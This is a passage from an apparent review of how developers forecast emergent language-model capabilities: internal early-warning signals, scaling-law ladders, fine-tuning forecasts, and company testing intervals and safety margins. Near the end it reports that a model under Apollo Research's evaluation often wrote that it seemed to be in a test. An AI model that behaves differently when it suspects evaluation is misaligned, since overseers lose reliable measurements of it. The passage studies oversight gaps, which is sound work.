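The alarm's timing was more stable as a proportion of the time to emergence. In 80 runs, including those in the harder language with the combined signal, the median was 84.3%. The middle half of the runs fell between 82.5% and 86.5%, and the full range was 74% to 90%. The ability therefore appeared at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. If this proportion held for a run in which an ability appeared on day 40, the alarm would come on about day 34.

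Howe found this pattern after the fact, so a third blind test used a new learning rate and an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. All five runs fell inside it, with ratios between 1.16 and 1.23. But the interval is much wider than the original one. An alarm at step 5,000 would give a forecast of steps 5,550 to 6,800, a range of 1,250 steps instead of 300. Five successes are also weak evidence, compatible with a true coverage as low as 48%. Howe's only explanation for the 84% is an untested hypothesis that copying competes with other patterns the model could learn.

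### Public checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo

Howe also looked for the early signal in the public checkpoints of five Pythia training runs, at 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. After 1.07 billion tokens, the models' copying advantage was almost zero (0.02 nats), but the previous-token score was already 0.37, about ten times its starting level. By the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the copying advantage had risen to 9.7 nats.

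The order was the same in two generations of another open model family, OLMo, which use different architectures and data. In the first, the previous-token score was 0.43 at 8 billion tokens, while the copying advantage was still 0.71 nats, and the models passed the 2-nat level by 12 billion. In OLMo-2, the early signal was present at 1 billion tokens, when there was no copying ability, and that ability had appeared by 21 billion, the next checkpoint compared. Aoyama and colleagues had left OLMo out of their study because they thought its first checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, would come too late.

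These checks show that the early signal comes first in models that Howe didn't train, but not whether it predicts the timing of an individual run. All five Pythia runs used the same batch size and sequence length, and all changed between the same two checkpoints, so someone who always guessed 2.1 billion tokens would have been right every time. To test a forecast for individual runs, researchers need several runs with the same settings but different timing, and checkpoints close enough together to measure the difference.

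Using the ten-seed Pythia models of van der Wal and colleagues would solve only half of this problem. In Howe's experiment, the slowest of the 30 runs took 1.31 times as long as the fastest. If Pythia seeds vary by a similar amount, most would still change between the same two checkpoints, because the amount of training doubles between them.

The Pythia checkpoints also show that a model can lose an ability during training. The induction score of one 70-million-parameter model had fallen from 0.93 to 0.36 by the time it had trained on 67 billion tokens. A halving search through the checkpoints could miss such a decline.

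### How other internal signals compare

Researchers have proposed several internal warning signals that can be used without knowing which circuit produces an ability. One is the local learning coefficient, which is low when many small changes to a model's parameters leave its loss almost unchanged. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked this coefficient through training and found that it changed at about the same points as the models' structure and behavior. But Barez and colleagues note that researchers have matched these changes to known events only after training. Without forecasts, there is no lead time or false-alarm rate to compare with Howe's.

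Most of the other tests use grokking, in which a small model quickly memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) recorded the probabilities that a model gave to 100 correct answers and fitted a linear model to how they changed over short stretches of training. A poor fit suggests that a transition is under way. With their chosen threshold for raising an alarm, the method caught four of five runs that went on to generalize, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but it also raised alarms in six of twelve runs that didn't.

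A looser threshold caught all five transitions but gave 11 false alarms in the 12 other runs. A stricter one caught two transitions and gave three false alarms. On another set of seeds, the chosen rule gave almost no alarms and missed every transition.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured spectral entropy, which is how evenly a model's internal activity spreads over different directions. In all ten runs on modular addition, entropy fell sharply before the model generalized. The average lead was 1,020 steps, about 7% of the training time those runs needed. On a second task, combining permutations, the drop came early enough to serve as a warning in only five of ten runs. Entropy also collapsed in a simpler type of network that never generalized, so the signal can give false alarms.

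Truong and colleagues calculated the critical level of 0.609 as the average entropy when models generalized, so it is less useful as a warning than it sounds. The reported 1,020-step lead comes from a different rule, which looks for an unusually fast fall in entropy.

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) measures how much the order of two training updates affects the result. On modular arithmetic, this signal began to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before the models generalized, but it also grew 30- to 50-fold on operations that they never learned. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) reports no false positives on two further tasks, but that count only shows that the six control runs never generalized. It doesn't show whether the signal stayed below the alarm level in those runs.

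Xu's leads could be as long as 97% of the training time, but a long lead can leave the timing of generalization almost unknown. In three runs with the same settings on a task about nested parentheses, the run with the earliest alarm generalized last. The alarms came at steps 1,000, 9,000 and 13,500, and the runs generalized at steps 44,000, 32,000 and 29,000, respectively.

| Signal and task | Transitions caught in advance | Typical lead (steps) | False alarms |
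|---|---|---|---|
| Howe, simple signal, original language | 30 of 30 | 975 | 0 of 15 |
| Howe, combined signal, harder language | 10 of 10 | 1,900 | 0 of 10 |
| Wang and colleagues, modular addition | 4 of 5 | 1,068 | 6 of 12 |
| Truong and colleagues, modular addition | 10 of 10 | 1,020 | No rate given; signal also appeared in networks that never generalized |
| Xu, modular arithmetic | 12 of 12 | 600 to 1,600 | No rate given; signal also grew on operations never learned |

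The step counts come from different tasks, so the false-alarm column is the more useful comparison. Howe's signal does best there, partly because Howe knew which circuit to measure. Howe also tried a general spectral signal on grokking. It seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but failed on new runs. It gave false alarms on runs that never generalized, and it had mostly been detecting changes Howe had made to the training.

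In Howe's grokking experiments, 466 runs in all, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, with few false alarms on ordinary runs. When Howe changed the training method, this warning time collapsed. The change disrupted the same features that had prevented false alarms. A developer would therefore have to recheck a warning system whenever the training method changed.

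### Applying the method to other abilities

Howe, the study's only author, trained 118 small language models on a single consumer graphics card. Howe logged each rule publicly before its blind test, but in a personal repository rather than with an outside registry. The forecasts cover one ability, whose precursor was already known from four years of research on induction heads. Nobody has identified a comparable precursor for finding software vulnerabilities or planning a cyberattack.

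The attention-patching experiments by Baherwani and colleagues suggest one way to look for precursors, but the method works only after a model has learned the task. A developer might find the influential heads in one model and watch for similar heads in the next, but would still have to show that these heads form early enough to give a warning.

Blocked runs may be easier to produce. Howe suggests that developers build a library of them by removing the training data an ability needs or by limiting the architecture. Similar models already exist at a larger scale. Barez and colleagues describe 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on 550 billion tokens, filtered to keep the models from learning material related to biological hazards. Any alarm for that knowledge in the filtered models would be a false alarm. A developer of a frontier model would have to decide whether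 to trust an alarm tested on models of this size when using it on a much larger one.

Where no precursor circuit is known, easier skills might serve as the early sign instead. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that skills emerge in much the same order in models from 410 million to 13 billion parameters, even across families trained on different data. It proposes using this order to check whether a model in training is ahead of or behind schedule. If the order is stable, a developer could use it to predict which skill will emerge next, but a warning system would also need estimates of how soon that skill will emerge and how often a predicted skill never does.

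## Predicting a large model from a ladder of small ones

Signals inside a model can give a warning only once the large run is under way. To know what a model will be able to do before paying to train it, a developer has to forecast from smaller models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known attempt. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor, $L(C) = aC^b + c$, to the loss of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The law accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data.

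OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, the programming test that Hu and colleagues later used. The models in this fit had at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula was

$$-\mathrm{E}[\log \text{pass rate}(C)] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

where the average runs over a group of problems. This is close to the law behind PassUntil, with compute in place of parameters. OpenAI recorded its forecasts before training finished and used only information available before it began.

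The company sorted the problems into six groups by how well the small models did on them. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reported that its forecasts for the other five were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

The fit left out the 15 hardest problems, about 9% of the total. Very low pass rates are hard to measure, so OpenAI kept only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once, given many attempts. This rule excludes problems that small models never solve, where a jump would be most surprising. The result is therefore good evidence that an already measurable ability can grow predictably over a thousandfold increase in compute, but it provides no evidence about abilities that small models lack.

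An average of log pass rates also differs from a test score. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the average corresponds to a pass rate of 30%, but the expected score is 50%. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so outsiders can't reconstruct the forecast.

In the same report, GPT-4 reversed the trend on one task, Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen as OpenAI's earlier models grew, so extending that trend would have predicted a further decline for GPT-4.

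### From scale to loss to score: the OLMo ladder

The OLMo 2 models are a better test case because their developers published the sizes, the data and the results. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) forecasts the scores of two of them, one with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, the other with 13 billion and 5 trillion. The ladder combined four model sizes (190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters) with four amounts of training data (20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter), which gave 16 models. Training all 16 took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, less than 1% of the compute for the two targets.

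The forecast has two steps. The first predicts the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark, in bits per byte of text, from the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The second converts that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve that starts near chance at high loss and approaches 100% at low loss:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

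Bhagia and colleagues fitted the first step to the 16 finished models. They could also use about 1,400 checkpoints for the second step, because checkpoints and finished models fell on roughly the same curve.

| Benchmark | Error at 7 billion (points) | Error at 13 billion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
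| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| Average | 3.8 | 4.2 |

The forecasts were least accurate on the two ARC tests of school science, where the first step overestimated the loss by 7% to 16%. The second step can magnify a small error in loss. On HellaSwag, which has the steepest of the eight fitted curves, an error of 0.01 bits per byte changes the predicted accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

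When Bhagia and colleagues cut the ladder's compute to about 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's, the relative error of its MMLU prediction rose from 1.3% to about 12%. With total compute fixed, adding larger models to the ladder improved predictions more than training the small ones for longer.

They also looked for a way to tell in advance which forecasts to trust. Across ten tasks, the fluctuation in loss over the last ten checkpoints of a 1.3-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.82 with the error of the second step. But most of that correlation comes from one task, WinoGrande, and across the other nine it is only about 0.33.

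### The jump that the ladder missed

All these scores come from a format in which the tester measures the model's loss on each possible answer separately and counts the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. In the more common format, the prompt lists the options and the model replies with a letter. Small models score at chance in that format, so their scores showed no trend to fit.

Across the two large models' checkpoints, accuracy in the letter format stayed at chance, rose quickly, and then improved slowly. The quick rise came at about 70,000 training steps in the smaller one and about 20,000 in the larger. Given their batch sizes, those points correspond to roughly 1.2 × 10²² and 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, six or seven times the compute of the largest ladder run. The close agreement may be a coincidence, because there are only two models and the step counts are approximate.

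Within each model, scores rose at the same time on every benchmark, most likely because the model had learned to match an option to its letter, a skill that all the tests need. A similar problem split the Qwen runs of Zhao and colleagues, where many models failed because they gave no valid answer. On MMLU, the ladder predicted well how the model would rank the answers, but nothing in it indicated when the model would become able to pick a letter.

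Bhagia and colleagues could forecast the final MMLU score in this format to within 0.4 points, but only by fitting the second step to the target model's own checkpoints from after the jump. By then, the 7-billion-parameter run was about half finished and the 13-billion-parameter run about a quarter finished.

### How many tasks follow a law

Eight benchmarks that researchers chose partly for their low noise may make performance look more predictable than it is. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks on which Samir Gadre and colleagues had tested models in 2024. They plotted each task's score against loss and checked whether the points lay close to a curve that becomes a straight line after an exponential transformation of the loss. The points did for 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction,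 were too noisy, had no trend, or rose in an S-shaped breakthrough.

The details of the test also mattered. Ten tasks appeared in two sets of experiments. On one of them, CommonsenseQA, the trend was clean in one set but changed direction in the other, and the two sets used different numbers of answer options. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which training data looked better. Lourie and colleagues left Social IQa out of their analysis because an older version of the testing software had wrong answers marked as correct.

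The 39% is based on the shapes of curves, so it isn't the share of tasks that someone could forecast. A task with an S-shaped curve counts as irregular, although Bhagia and colleagues forecast several benchmarks with S-shaped curves. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set of experiments only because those models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues limit the finding to current practice and expect that better methods could improve on it.

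The researchers they criticize also did not claim that every task is predictable. According to Bhagia and colleagues, Gadre's team forecast the average error over 17 tasks. A jump from 25% to 75% on one of those tasks would move the average by only three points. Yangyi Chen and colleagues also predict scores from loss, but according to Krajewski and colleagues, they fit that relation only after an ability has emerged. Both points are valid replies to the criticism, but neither helps a developer worried about one dangerous ability that no existing model has.

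### Skipping the loss, or learning the curve

Krajewski and colleagues used 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, to forecast scores on many benchmarks. Their power law has two constants and predicts scores directly from compute, without first predicting loss. On the same held-out models, its average error was 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 points for the two-step forecasts. The two-step forecasts were less accurate because errors in the predicted loss carried over into the score.

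Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted scores in a single step, the average error rose above 30 points. The results are compatible because their one-step formula had seven constants to fit to 16 models, while Krajewski's team fitted a formula with two constants to many more runs, all with the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

The direct law still had errors of 5.6 points on grade-school math and 3.0 on HellaSwag. Krajewski and colleagues state that each task has a compute threshold below which the fits are fragile. When they trained another series of models on ordinary web text alone, scores on code and math stayed at chance throughout, so a curve fitted to those scores could not have predicted how a model trained on code would do.

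*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a network of 19.5 million parameters on 144 public training runs. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicts the scores for the rest. Its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the actual results, and it also worked on larger models and on tasks that were not in its training data. About 90% of its advantage over the S-shaped formula came from using earlier scores in the same run, and the rest came from using the losses on individual tokens.

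The method's average error of 2.0 points is less impressive on tasks where scores vary little. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training runs gives an error of only 3.9 points. The method also needs the target run to have started, so it can't forecast a run that is still being planned.

| Forecast | Target's compute, relative to the largest run or partial run used | Average error |
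|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, HumanEval | At least 1,000 times | No figure given |
| Bhagia and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | About 80 times | 3.8 points |
| Bhagia and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | About 200 times | 4.2 points |
| Krajewski and colleagues, direct law | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points |
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | Up to 5 times | 2.0 points |

The benchmarks differ, so the errors don't rank the methods. But the smallest errors come from forecasts over the shortest distances.

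### Poorly tuned small models

Some of the irregularity may come from the small models themselves. Before training, the developer chooses settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and batch size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked how much tuning of these settings it takes before a scaling law appears. They fitted a law for pretraining loss, rather than task scores, to models with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters and tested it at 268 million.

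At each size, they tried random combinations of seven settings and kept the best result. With four combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the law was too noisy to estimate, and with 64 it was clear but extrapolated poorly. With 256, it predicted the larger models accurately. Other choices, such as how to count parameters, mattered much less, though lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the squared error on the test models by 98%.

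Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The next table gives the chance of finding at least one such combination.

| Combinations tried | 4 million parameters | 134 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 73% |
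| 16 | 73% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 99.5% | Over 99.99% |

The same modest search therefore leaves small models further from their best than large ones. The researchers describe this with an effective number of hyperparameters, $\gamma$, and expect the remaining error after $M$ tries to shrink as $M^{-2/\gamma}$. Quadrupling the number of tries halves the error if $\gamma$ is 4 and divides it by 16 if $\gamma$ is 1. In their experiments, $\gamma$ fell to about 1 as models grew.

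Tuning 256 combinations at each of the four small sizes would take about as much compute as five runs at 268 million parameters. That would be too much compute for predicting one run of that size, but worthwhile for a target with billions of parameters, since a single billion-parameter run takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

### How tuning can imitate or hide a transition

The uneven tuning error found in these experiments could easily produce a false capability transition, though the experiments didn't look for transitions. Suppose success on a task follows the smooth law from the PassUntil experiments, with $\alpha = 0.5$, and poor tuning doubles $-\log$ success in the smallest model but has less effect at each larger size.

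| Relative scale | Success, well tuned | Success, poorly tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 14% | 7% |
| 8 | 24% | 21% |
| 16 | 37% | 37% |

On a test of 100 questions, the poorly tuned series seems to have no ability at first and then improve suddenly, even though the underlying ability grows steadily. A line through the first three poorly tuned models also gives too high a forecast, predicting 76% success at a relative scale of 64, where the true rate is 61%.

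Poor tuning can also hide a transition. If the only model near the transition point is trained with a bad learning rate, it may end up with the loss of a model half its size and score like that smaller model. The ability will then seem to appear one rung higher. If that rung is the model the developer plans to release, the developer will get no warning from the smaller models.

Plotting scores against loss helps in both cases. Earlier research found that models trained on the same data tend to have similar abilities at the same loss, and Lourie and colleagues saw the same pattern in their small models, even with randomly chosen architectures. A badly tuned model therefore still lies on the curve, but at a higher loss. This check fails if the training data changes between rungs.

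Lourie and colleagues also recommend testing a few widely separated sizes rather than many neighboring ones, because a wider range gives a better estimate of a smooth scaling law's slope. This advice conflicts with a search for transitions, since closely spaced sizes are better for finding where a curve jumps.

### Why small errors grow with distance

A long extrapolation is risky even with perfect tuning. Loss flattens towards a floor as models grow, and the losses of small models are too far above that floor to show where it is. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to separate samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data but spread apart beyond it.

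Two made-up laws show how this happens. With $x$ as model size divided by 4 million parameters, take

$$L_1 = 0.50 + 1.00\,x^{-0.200}, \qquad L_2 = 0.70 + 0.80\,x^{-0.266}$$

Between 4 and 34 million parameters, they differ by at most about 0.006, which noise could easily hide. They differ by 0.03 at 268 million and by 0.11 at 40 billion. On a score curve as steep as HellaSwag's, even a difference of 0.03 can change the score by up to seven points.

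The same uncertainty can change which of two designs looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two placements of a transformer's normalization layers, which keep its internal signals at a steady size. The fitted curves predicted that the worse performer would eventually overtake the other if each design had its own floor, but not if the two shared one. The researchers trusted the part of the curves close to the data, where the design that is now standard was ahead.

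All of this assumes a smooth curve. The addition experiments showed that extrapolation fails when the curve breaks sharply beyond the largest run, however small the errors are.

### Moving the transition to smaller models

When every available model scores at chance, a developer can try changing the models instead of the formula. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data makes it appear in even weaker ones. They used this pattern to predict how capable a model must be to show the ability without fine-tuning, given only a few examples in its prompt.

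They measured scale by pretraining loss $L$ and described each task's score with a flat line that turns upward at a corner:

$$\mathrm{Perf} = A \max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

Here $B$ is the floor, $A$ is the slope after the corner, and $E$ is the loss at which the score starts to rise. This corner comes earlier than the 50% transition point. The corner depends on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$:

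$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Snell and colleagues fitted both formulas together, then set $D$ to the number of examples in the prompt. The following numbers are for a made-up case with $k = 0.05$, $\alpha = 1$ and $C = 1.70$.

| Examples | Loss at which the score starts to rise |
|---|---|
| 8,000 (fine-tuning) | 2.15 |
| 1,000 (fine-tuning) | 2.05 |
| 250 (fine-tuning) | 1.98 |
| 5 (in the prompt) | 1.78 (forecast) |

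A small model whose loss falls to 1.90 during training passes the first three corners but never reaches the fourth, so its checkpoints can locate only the first three. The forecast depends most on the smallest fine-tuning sets that still show a corner, which often contain a few hundred examples.

The test used OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of the smallest model, which was at or close to chance on all four tasks, and used the two larger models to find the true corner. The forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true corner on every task. To see how early they could have made the forecast, they removed the later checkpoints and compared the compute used to train the last remaining one with the compute used to train the first model that showed the ability.

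| Task | How far ahead the forecast worked, in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The GSM8K figure is slightly too favorable, because one forecast made with more data narrowly failed. The standard of 0.1 nats is also looser than it sounds for large models. Snell and colleagues' conversion for Meta's LLaMA 2 implies that a model would need 325 billion parameters to improve on the 70-billion-parameter model by about 0.15 nats. An error of 0.1 nats there would correspond to roughly a threefold difference in model size.

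The method also correctly predicted that a second version of OpenLLaMA, trained on different data, would start to improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. The predicted loss was again within 0.1 nats of the actual one.

APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, was a harder case. The LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of the problems on the first attempt. Snell and colleagues forecast that performance would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this because they didn't have a larger model trained on the same data.

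They don't know why fine-tuning moves the corner. It might speed up a change that further pretraining would have brought, or it might bring out an ability the model already has. In the second case, the fine-tuned result is a finding about the small model as well as a forecast for a large one, because anyone who can fine-tune the small model can use the ability now.

Snell and colleagues also doubt that narrow fine-tuning will work as well for agents, which have to combine many skills. A developer would also need training examples of the dangerous task, which may be hard to collect for a long cyberattack. Even where the method works, it predicts only two to four times ahead in compute, while OpenAI's forecast spanned a thousandfold increase, though for an ability that its small models already had.

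## Rules that tie testing to increases in compute

When small models lack an ability, developers can forecast it only a few-fold ahead in compute, so they have to keep testing as they scale up. Between September 2023 and May 2024, three AI companies published rules that set the interval between tests in terms of effective compute. All three later removed that interval.

### The first intervals

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also promised to test every three months, because fine-tuning and new tools can improve a model without further pretraining.

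OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had the shortest interval between tests. OpenAI planned to test before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or its researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, had the longest. DeepMind wrote only that it was "aiming" to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

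| First policy | Increase in effective compute before the next test | Time limit | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months | 6 times |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2 times | None | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 6 times, or 3 months of fine-tuning |

The number of tests a rule requires depends on how far apart a company's models are in compute. The two largest GPT-3 models differ by a factor of 13.6. If their training methods were equally efficient, a rule requiring a test at each fourfold increase in compute would have required testing one checkpoint, about 29% of the way through the larger run. A sixfold rule would also have required testing one, at 44%, and a twofold rule three, at 15%, 29% and 59%.

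A model in mid-training has not yet gone through some of the slow or expensive stages of fine-tuning. Anthropic therefore promised to fine-tune such models before testing them, and expected to adjust the difficulty of the tasks as it learned more.

### How a safety margin works

Tests at intervals protect a developer only if the alarm goes off early enough. Suppose a model reaches the policy threshold at effective compute $T$, the test raises an alarm from $T/m$ upwards, and the developer tests each time compute grows by a factor of $r$. In the worst case, one test falls just below $T/m$ and raises no alarm. The next comes just below $rT/m$, so the model can't pass the threshold between the two tests as long as

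$$m \geq r$$

Anthropic's figures were $m = 6$ and $r = 4$. In the worst case, the alarm would come at 67% of the threshold's compute, so compute could still grow by a factor of 1.5 before reaching the threshold. Anthropic wanted this margin so that training could continue while testers worked. In a run that uses compute at a steady rate, an alarm on a checkpoint from day 60 would leave at least 30 more days of training before the threshold.

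DeepMind's testing interval and safety margin were both sixfold increases in compute. If its tests had exactly that margin, then in the worst case the alarm would come only when the model reached the threshold, leaving no time to finish testing or prepare safeguards. OpenAI gave no figure for a margin and relied on forecasts. Its restrictions applied once OpenAI reached a risk level or expected to reach one, for instance because a new prompting technique had changed its projections.

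Even Anthropic's margin left little room for missing a warning sign. Testers can miss one because they elicited the model's capabilities poorly or because its random seed was unlucky. If the first test inside the margin misses the sign, the next comes at four times the compute. Assuming the first test is equally likely to fall anywhere in its possible range on a logarithmic scale, the next has a 71% chance of coming after the model has crossed the threshold. Testing at every doubling of compute with the same margin would guarantee at least two tests before the threshold. Anthropic wrote that it might move to a twofold interval for more dangerous models.

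After an alarm, Anthropic would activate the required safeguards and continue the training run if the safeguards were ready. If they were not, it would pause and investigate whether the test had been too cautious. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to its weights (the trained parameters) and consider deleting them.

### How fast a capability can rise

A sixfold margin works only if something measurable changes at one-sixth of the compute at which a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's 2023 threshold for autonomous replication, for example, was 50% overall success on a set of tasks. If success follows an S-shaped curve, the success rates below the 50% threshold depend on the width of the transition as follows:

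| Transition width | Success at one-sixth of the threshold's compute | At one-quarter | At one-half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 10 | 3% | 7% | 21% |
| 36 | 10% | 15% | 30% |

A developer who treats 10% success as a warning gets sixfold warning, meaning at one-sixth of the threshold's compute or earlier, only if the transition width is at least 36. With a width of 2, a model at one-sixth of the threshold's compute succeeds about once in 86,000 attempts, so ordinary tests would miss it. Closer spacing makes a run more likely to land inside a transition, as the calculations for model ladders showed, but it can't give sixfold warning if the transition is too narrow.

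Companies can instead use an easier task as an early warning. Anthropic planned to test in stages, starting with a simple multiple-choice test and giving harder tests only to models that did well on it. The developer still has to know how far ahead of the dangerous skill the easier one appears.

The time limits depend on a similar assumption about the pace of progress. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, examined Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the index rose by about 15.7 points a year, or about 4 points every three months. Claude Mythos Preview, two months later, scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6. A margin meant to cover three months of progress at the earlier pace would have been too small for this jump.

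That doesn't establish a lasting change in the trend. The analysis also reports a slope of 67.4 points per year since Opus 4.6, but only one later model, Mythos Preview, is included, which is too few to distinguish a steeper trend from a single large step. Either would be a problem for a developer who had set a margin using the old rate.

### What replaced the intervals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold interval but doubled the time limit to six months' worth of post-training improvements. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough tests and better methods.

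Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in the same revision. It still aspired to have a margin, but concluded that the science of testing was too immature to predict how large it should be. It instead required informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's results. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and required a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Such an argument can draw on more evidence than a fixed test, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

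Anthropic kept the fourfold interval in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) but removed it when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July 2026 version requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. For a model in internal use, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The 30 days start with that judgment rather than with a measured increase in compute, so the deadline gives no protection if Anthropic is slow to notice the risk.

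How much can change between reports depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic explains what it means by a doubled rate with an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months, and effective compute would triple between reports six months apart. At twice the pace, which is 81-fold a year, a fourfold increase takes 3.8 months, and effective compute would grow ninefold between reports.

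OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no fixed compute interval either. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that reasoning models had let OpenAI improve capabilities without major new training runs, so the company was building automated tests that it could run more often, with expert-led tests to check that the automated ones measured the right things. This is a good reason to add testing triggers for changes made after pretraining, but not to remove the trigger for large training runs.

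Google DeepMind (2025) replaced its sixfold interval with a plan to test its most powerful models regularly and adjust the tests if progress made the margin inadequate. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 revision, describes the framework as improved overall but criticizes it for still relying on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

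Competition influenced the revisions too. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because it fears that if careful companies pause, less careful ones will set the pace. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in its September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* that some safeguards have much less value to society unless other developers adopt them. These arguments concern pauses and safeguards, and they give no reason to test less often, since a company can test its own models whatever its competitors do.

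### Requirements in the EU, California and New York

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, to show that they comply with the act. Under the code, each developer chooses and justifies "trigger points" for additional tests during the model's life, including its training.

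A developer can define these testing points by training compute, time, stage of development, or a change in what the model may do and who can use it. The tests can be light, such as automated benchmarks, and don't have to meet the code's standards for a full evaluation. The developer must do a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. The code calls for a safety margin that allows for later improvements and poor elicitation, but doesn't specify its size.

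California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a risk assessment by the time they release a new frontier model, and to send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties.

### What developers tested in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Opus 4.6 to describe how the company tested it, covers several snapshots from training as well as the released version. The model had reached the top of most of the automated tests for AI research, so Anthropic could no longer use them to measure how far it was from the policy threshold. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

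The survey was forward-looking, as a margin should be, but it relied on the opinions of a small group inside the company instead of a measurement. Such a panel can notice weaknesses that a saturated benchmark misses, but it can't easily detect a capability that its members have not yet drawn out of the model.

Outside testers had little time to test the model before its release. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, received early checkpoints on January 24 and 26, and Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment, but the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that it would need substantial further experiments and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic published its own report on the risk of sabotage five days after the release.

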